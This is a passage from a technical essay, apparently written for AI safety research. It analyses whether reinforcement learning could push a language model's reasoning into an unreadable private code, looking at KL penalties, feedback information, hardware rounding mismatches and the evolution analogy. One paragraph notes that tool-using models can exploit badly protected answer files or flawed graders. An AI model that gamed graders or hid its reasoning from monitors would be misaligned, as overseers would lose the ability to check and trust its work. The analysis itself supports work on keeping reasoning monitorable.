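The KL penalty makes it possible to calculate how much of that head start survives. With a penalty of strength β, training maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another gains nothing, so r(y) − β log[π\*(y)/π_ref(y)] must be the same for every output y. Solving for π\* gives

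$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the reference model as a prior belief and the exponential as the evidence that updates it. For two outputs a and b, Z cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

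Suppose β is 0.05, every answer in ordinary prose fails and earns 0, and every answer in some strange, unreadable style succeeds and earns 1. The odds of the strange style then rise by a factor of e²⁰, or about 4.9 × 10⁸. If they started at 10⁻¹², they end at about 5 × 10⁻⁴, or one answer in 2,000. The model would still almost always answer in readable prose and fail.

This case is extreme, because ordinary prose usually succeeds some of the time. If the reference model's answers pass with probability q₁ in the strange style and q₀ in ordinary prose, the odds of the strange style rise by

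$$\frac{1-q_1+q_1e^{1/\beta}}{1-q_0+q_0e^{1/\beta}}$$

which is close to q₁/q₀ when β is small and q₀ is not. The table gives the factor for a strange style that always succeeds, at two strengths of the penalty. The weaker one is the value DeepSeek used for R1.

| Ordinary prose | β = 0.05 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| never succeeds | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁴³⁴ |
| succeeds once in 100 attempts | 100 | 100 |
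| always succeeds, but earns 0.03 less | 1.8 | 10¹³ |

Lowering the penalty weight β towards zero removes prose's head start on questions that prose can never answer, but doesn't change it on questions that prose sometimes answers. Dymetman (2026) proves the general result for pass-or-fail rewards in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the base model restricted to its passing outputs, with their relative odds unchanged. At exactly zero, every way of dividing the probability among passing outputs scores the same, so the objective no longer favours human-like text.

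The last row matters because developers often grade outputs on more than correctness. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training with different length penalties for different levels of reasoning effort. With a weak KL penalty, even a small bonus for brevity could in principle make a terse private notation the best choice.

Real training may also end up far from the optimum. In a toy example, Dymetman used sequences of three symbols from a set of three. The nine sequences whose first and last symbols matched counted as passing. The model chose each symbol by looking only at the one before it, so the easiest way to match the ends was to repeat one symbol throughout. With β at 0.1, the trained model put 97 per cent of its probability on a single sequence. The base model restricted to passing outputs would have given about half to the six sequences that the trained model dropped. The passing outputs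 that survive therefore depend partly on what the network can easily represent. For a pretrained language model this probably favours ordinary prose, but the reward doesn't guarantee it.

Replacing the reference model weakens the protection further. DeepSeek replaced it every 400 steps, so a run of 10,400 steps had 26 periods. If training reached the optimum in each period, then after k periods it would have multiplied the original probabilities by exp(kr/β). With β = 0.05, two periods give a factor of e⁴⁰, which would raise the odds of the strange style in the first example from 10⁻¹² to about 200,000 to one in its favour.

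Published recipes differ on whether to keep the penalty. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the best strength depends on the subject, and mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none. In the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert says that developers of reasoning models often dropped it before tool use arrived. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports dropping it because the model and its reference copy did not fit together in the memory of two graphics processors.

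Some developers keep a penalty for stability. In small tests that trained networks from scratch, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO got worse over time without one. But that penalty measured the network's distance from a recent snapshot of itself, so it would not keep a model close to human text.

A recipe can also contain a penalty that does little. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that the usual version of the penalty in GRPO follows a biased gradient and so doesn't optimise the intended objective. Another version, which adds the logarithm of the two models' probability ratio directly to the loss, has an average gradient of zero, so it should exert no pull on the model, whatever the coefficient. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model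 has moved a set distance. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that a penalty limits how far a model moves but not in which direction.

A complete private code is very unlikely to appear all at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that whole sequences can have astronomically small probabilities even though single tokens rarely have a probability of zero. Forty tokens in a row, each half as likely as the ordinary choice, are enough to bring a style's probability down to 10⁻¹². A style that improbable had only about one chance in 190,000 of appearing among R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers, so even without a penalty, training would almost certainly never have reinforced it.

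But a code could develop gradually, since a single odd word is much more likely to appear than a whole code, and each change can make the next one more probable. The unusual vocabulary in some models' reasoning fits this pattern. The starting point is a good reason to expect a language model's reasoning to stay readable for longer than an evolved design would, but without a fixed reference it doesn't permanently limit how far the reasoning can drift.

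### How much the feedback can specify

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per answer, and often less. If the model passes with probability p, the average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 when p is one half, about 0.47 when p is 0.1, and zero when the model always passes or always fails. On questions the model always solves, as *ExTra* (2026) proves for GRPO, only the KL penalty still acts, if there is one, and it pulls the model back toward the reference.

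Thompson tested 50 circuits in each of 5,000 generations, for 250,000 tests in all. His equipment measured voltages finely, but the search used only the ranking of the circuits. Fifty circuits can be ranked in 50! ways, so each generation gave the search at most log₂ 50! ≈ 214 bits of information, or about 4.3 bits per test.

| | Thompson's run | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 250,000 | 5.3 million |
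| What the search could adjust | 1,800 bits | 671 billion weights |
| Most information per test | 4.3 bits | 1 bit |
| Most information in all | 1.1 million bits | 5.3 million bits |
| Most information per adjustable bit or weight | about 600 bits | about 0.000008 bits |

These are upper limits, and noise and repetition would have reduced both.

The feedback in Thompson's run carried enough information, in principle, to determine every bit of the string that encoded the circuit hundreds of times over. R1-Zero's rewards carried only enough to determine a tiny part of the network, so the rest of its mechanism must come from pretraining. On this argument, an evolved circuit is evidence of what selection can build from nothing, but a language model trained with reinforcement learning mostly reflects its pretraining.

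However, the number of bits of feedback is a poor measure of how much a model changes. One bit is enough to choose between English and Chinese if the model can already write both, and that choice matters a great deal to a reader. A small amount of feedback is therefore a better reason to expect the mechanism to stay the same than to expect the trace to stay readable.

Newer training methods also give much more feedback. DeepSeek-V4 began with specialist models trained by reinforcement learning, on settings close to those of earlier DeepSeek models. A single student then learned from more than ten of these specialists. The student wrote its own answers, and at each position training compared its probabilities for the entire vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens with a specialist's. The loss was

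$$\sum_i w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

where E_i is a specialist and w_i its weight. This KL term pulls the student toward models that have already been through reinforcement learning, not toward human text. If a specialist had developed an odd shorthand, the student would probably learn it too.

*Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026) compares the two kinds of feedback on one task. A "speaker" network received examples of a hidden rule and sent eight symbols from an alphabet of 32. An "executor" network, which did not receive the examples, used the symbols to apply the rule to a new grid. In one condition, the speaker's only feedback was whether the executor had succeeded. In the other, the executor's error gradient passed back through the symbols.

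With reward alone, which gives less feedback than the gradient, the speaker used only about 50 labels for 239 families of rules. Its messages identified the right family in 9 per cent of cases, compared with 42 per cent with the gradient. But the rewarded code was more consistent. In a test with thirty simple operations, the speaker gave each operation its usual message 87 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent with the gradient. Although the rewarded code was less informative, a person could compile a dictionary of it more easily, with many ambiguous entries.

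Under some training schedules, the rewarded speaker ended up sending almost the same message whatever it saw. Capone repeated the game with a pretrained language model in a small pilot, and the same thing happened in all eight runs that lacked an extra reward for informative messages.

### Which accidents the search can use

Thompson's search could exploit any property of the chip that changed the output voltage. Language model training can exploit an accidental property of the hardware only if that property affects the reward and the update reflects how the weights influence that property.

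Most physical accidents fail the first test. If the reward depends only on the text, the processor's temperature or radio emissions can affect it only by changing a token. Rounding errors can change tokens because they alter the probabilities from which the model samples.

Developers usually sample answers with one program, such as vLLM, and calculate updates with another, such as Megatron. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that both programs load the same weights but give the same token different probabilities, because they add numbers in different orders and with different precision. The average difference is small, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found differences of up to 1.0 in extreme cases, where one program gave a token a probability near 1 and the other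 gave it a probability near 0.

Let μ be the sampling program's probabilities and π the training program's. Developers can correct for the mismatch by giving each answer a weight of π/μ, since

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)\right]$$

In practice, developers often apply this correction token by token. A token with probability 0.5 in the sampler and 0.4 in the trainer gets a weight of 0.8. According to *FP8-RL* (2026), the mismatch can destabilize training or make it collapse, and developers cap or drop extreme weights to keep the correction from adding too much noise.

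So rounding errors can affect the reward, and the update can make a successful text more likely, whatever produced it. But the update has no term for how a change in the weights would change the sampler's rounding, just as backpropagation had none in Foerster's linear network. In DeepSeek-V4, the sampler uses some weights rounded to four bits. The trainer simulates this rounding when it calculates probabilities, but calculates the gradient as if the rounding had not happened.

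*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) notes that weights tuned in the training program may not be the best ones for the sampling program, which runs the model when people use it. Thompson's circuits, by contrast, worked best where he had tested them. A language model trained by policy gradient is therefore unlikely to develop a mechanism that depends on the quirks of its processor.

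Evolution strategies don't have this blind spot. They measure the score of a running system, so they could exploit a rounding error that recurred reliably and raised the score. Miller and Hartmann's search exploited errors that stayed fixed between tests and avoided those that changed. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the numerical gap stayed about the same size throughout training, while the gap caused by sampling with outdated weights grew with the updates. A constant average size doesn't mean the same errors recur. Engineers are making the calculations more repeatable, partly with code whose results don't depend on how many requests it processes together. That would help an evolutionary search exploit whatever errors remained.

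A language model with access to tools can exploit another kind of accident, such as a badly protected answer file or a flaw in the program that grades its work. These accidents pass both tests, because exploiting them raises the reward and the model does so through commands it writes as text, which the update can reinforce. A transcript records those commands, so the exploit is easier to discover than the current through Layzell's oscilloscope.

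This argument rules out only one source of unreadable mechanisms. A neural network that ran on exact arithmetic would still have billions of weights that nobody could interpret.

### Counting designs

Another argument needs no details about the search. Suppose that N_r readable designs and N_u unreadable ones reach a given score. A search that picks among them at random finds a readable one with probability

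$$\frac{N_r}{N_r+N_u}$$

If people can follow only a small minority of the designs that work, the chance that a search selecting only for performance will find one of them is close to zero. Thompson relied on similar reasoning when he accepted circuits regardless of which of the two tones produced the high output.

The search picks bit strings, and many strings can encode the same design. Suppose a simple circuit works whenever 300 of Thompson's 1,800 bits have the right values. The other 1,500 bits are free, so 2¹⁵⁰⁰ strings encode it. A complex circuit that needs 600 particular bits has only 2¹²⁰⁰ strings. Matching the simple circuit's number of strings would therefore take 2³⁰⁰ working complex circuits, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. That many could exist, because there are 2⁶⁰⁰ ways to set 600 bits and only one in 2³⁰⁰ would have to work. Nobody knows the real proportion.

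This advantage of simple designs is a case of simplicity bias. In 2018, Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis gave a general upper limit on the probability that a random input produces a particular output x:

$$P(x) \le 2^{-aK(x)-b}$$

Here K(x) is an estimate of the length of the shortest description of x, and a and b are constants that depend on the system. Under fairly broad conditions, any one complex output is therefore unlikely, although there may be so many complex outputs that together they are common. The result also applies only to what a system produces, not to how it works inside. The behaviour of Thompson's tone discriminator is easy to describe, but many different mechanisms, some very complicated, could produce it.

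Mutation adds a bias of its own. Thompson's search changed an average of 2.7 bits per string, or 0.0015 per bit, so if k bits matter, a copy escapes damage with probability

$$(1-0.0015)^k \approx e^{-0.0015k}$$

That is about 64 per cent for a circuit with 300 important bits and 41 per cent for one with 600. If the two score equally well and crossover plays no part, the number of copies of the smaller circuit grows relative to the larger by a factor of about 1.6 each generation, or about 90 over ten generations. This calculation supports Thompson's suspicion that mutation had kept the working core of his circuit small. When programs can grow, similar pressure can make them larger. Langdon's programs added useless code, which made them less likely to be damaged by crossover.

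Both biases favour designs that depend on few bits, but this does not lead directly to readability. Thompson's small core was still hard to explain. The biases do mean that counting working designs does not predict what a search will find.

Thompson's search also never sampled the whole space of strings. Two random strings of 1,800 bits differ in about 900 places, but his fifty strings had become very similar before their scores began to rise. After that, the result depended on which improvements were within a few mutations of those strings. Unreadable designs could be extremely common in the whole space and still be too many mutations away for the search to find.

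The counting argument is weaker still for a language model's chain of thought. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of a thousand tokens, almost all of them gibberish, but a pretrained model writes prose because it gives the gibberish very little probability. The relevant quantity is the share of probability, not the share of texts:

$$\frac{\sum_{y\ \text{readable and passing}}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\sum_{y\ \text{passing}}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

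By Dymetman's result, this is also the share that a very weak KL penalty would ideally preserve.

Phrases that neither help nor harm can still spread by chance. In population genetics, a neutral variant's chance of taking over a population equals its initial share. If neutral phrases spread in roughly the same way, a common phrase is more likely than a rare one to become a habit. But a model writes so many phrases that a few of the rare ones could still become habits.

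Counting arguments apply better to the mechanism that produces the text. Many settings of the weights produce nearly the same text, and a reward for results does not distinguish between them. But pretraining mostly determines which of them a model ends up with, so the argument gives little reason to blame reinforcement learning.

### The dispute over the evolution analogy

Discussions of AI risk often compare AI training with biological evolution. In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that the comparison is misleading. Evolution selected genes, which set up the brain's systems for learning and reward. Brains then learned far more within a lifetime than the genes contained, and evolution couldn't supervise or correct that learning. AI training, by contrast, adjusts a network's weights directly. Pope was disputing a prediction that AI systems would suddenly become too capable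 for their developers to control, but his argument also bears on whether a learning process can escape the influence of the process that produced it.

Pope's critics have a new argument based on long chains of thought. A model that reasons for many thousands of tokens does much of its work in a process that nobody directs step by step, which looks more like learning within a lifetime. Pope's defenders reply that training can act on the contents of the chain of thought, whereas evolution cannot write an animal's experiences into its genes. A model also keeps the weights it learned from human text, while every animal has to learn from scratch.

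The difference described in the first reply is real, but it doesn't show that reasoning will stay readable. Because training can act on the chain of thought, a developer can reward clear language, but a reward for results also reinforces every odd phrase in a successful answer. Developers could also move the reasoning from words into the network's internal states, where a reward for clear language would have nothing to act on.

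Pope's objection is weaker against artificial evolution than against biological evolution. In Thompson's experiment, the evolved string set the circuit's connections directly, and the circuit learned nothing during its test. In this respect, an evolved circuit is a better analogue for a network's weights than an animal is. Evolving a circuit still differs from training a network in its starting point, feedback and access to physical accidents.

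Others use biology to argue that evolution need not produce unreadable designs. Physiologists can explain the heart's pacemaker and the pumps in a cell membrane, although nothing selected those parts for being easy to understand. One proposed reason is that sexual reproduction combines each gene with a new set of other genes in every generation, which works against genes that function only in one exact combination.

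Thompson's run doesn't test this idea, even though it used crossover for most offspring. Once the population became uniform, crossover mostly joined nearly identical strings, so there were few combinations to break up. Biology is also a less hopeful precedent for parts that process information. Researchers understand how a heart pumps blood much better than how a brain reaches a decision, and a language model's task is closer to the brain's.
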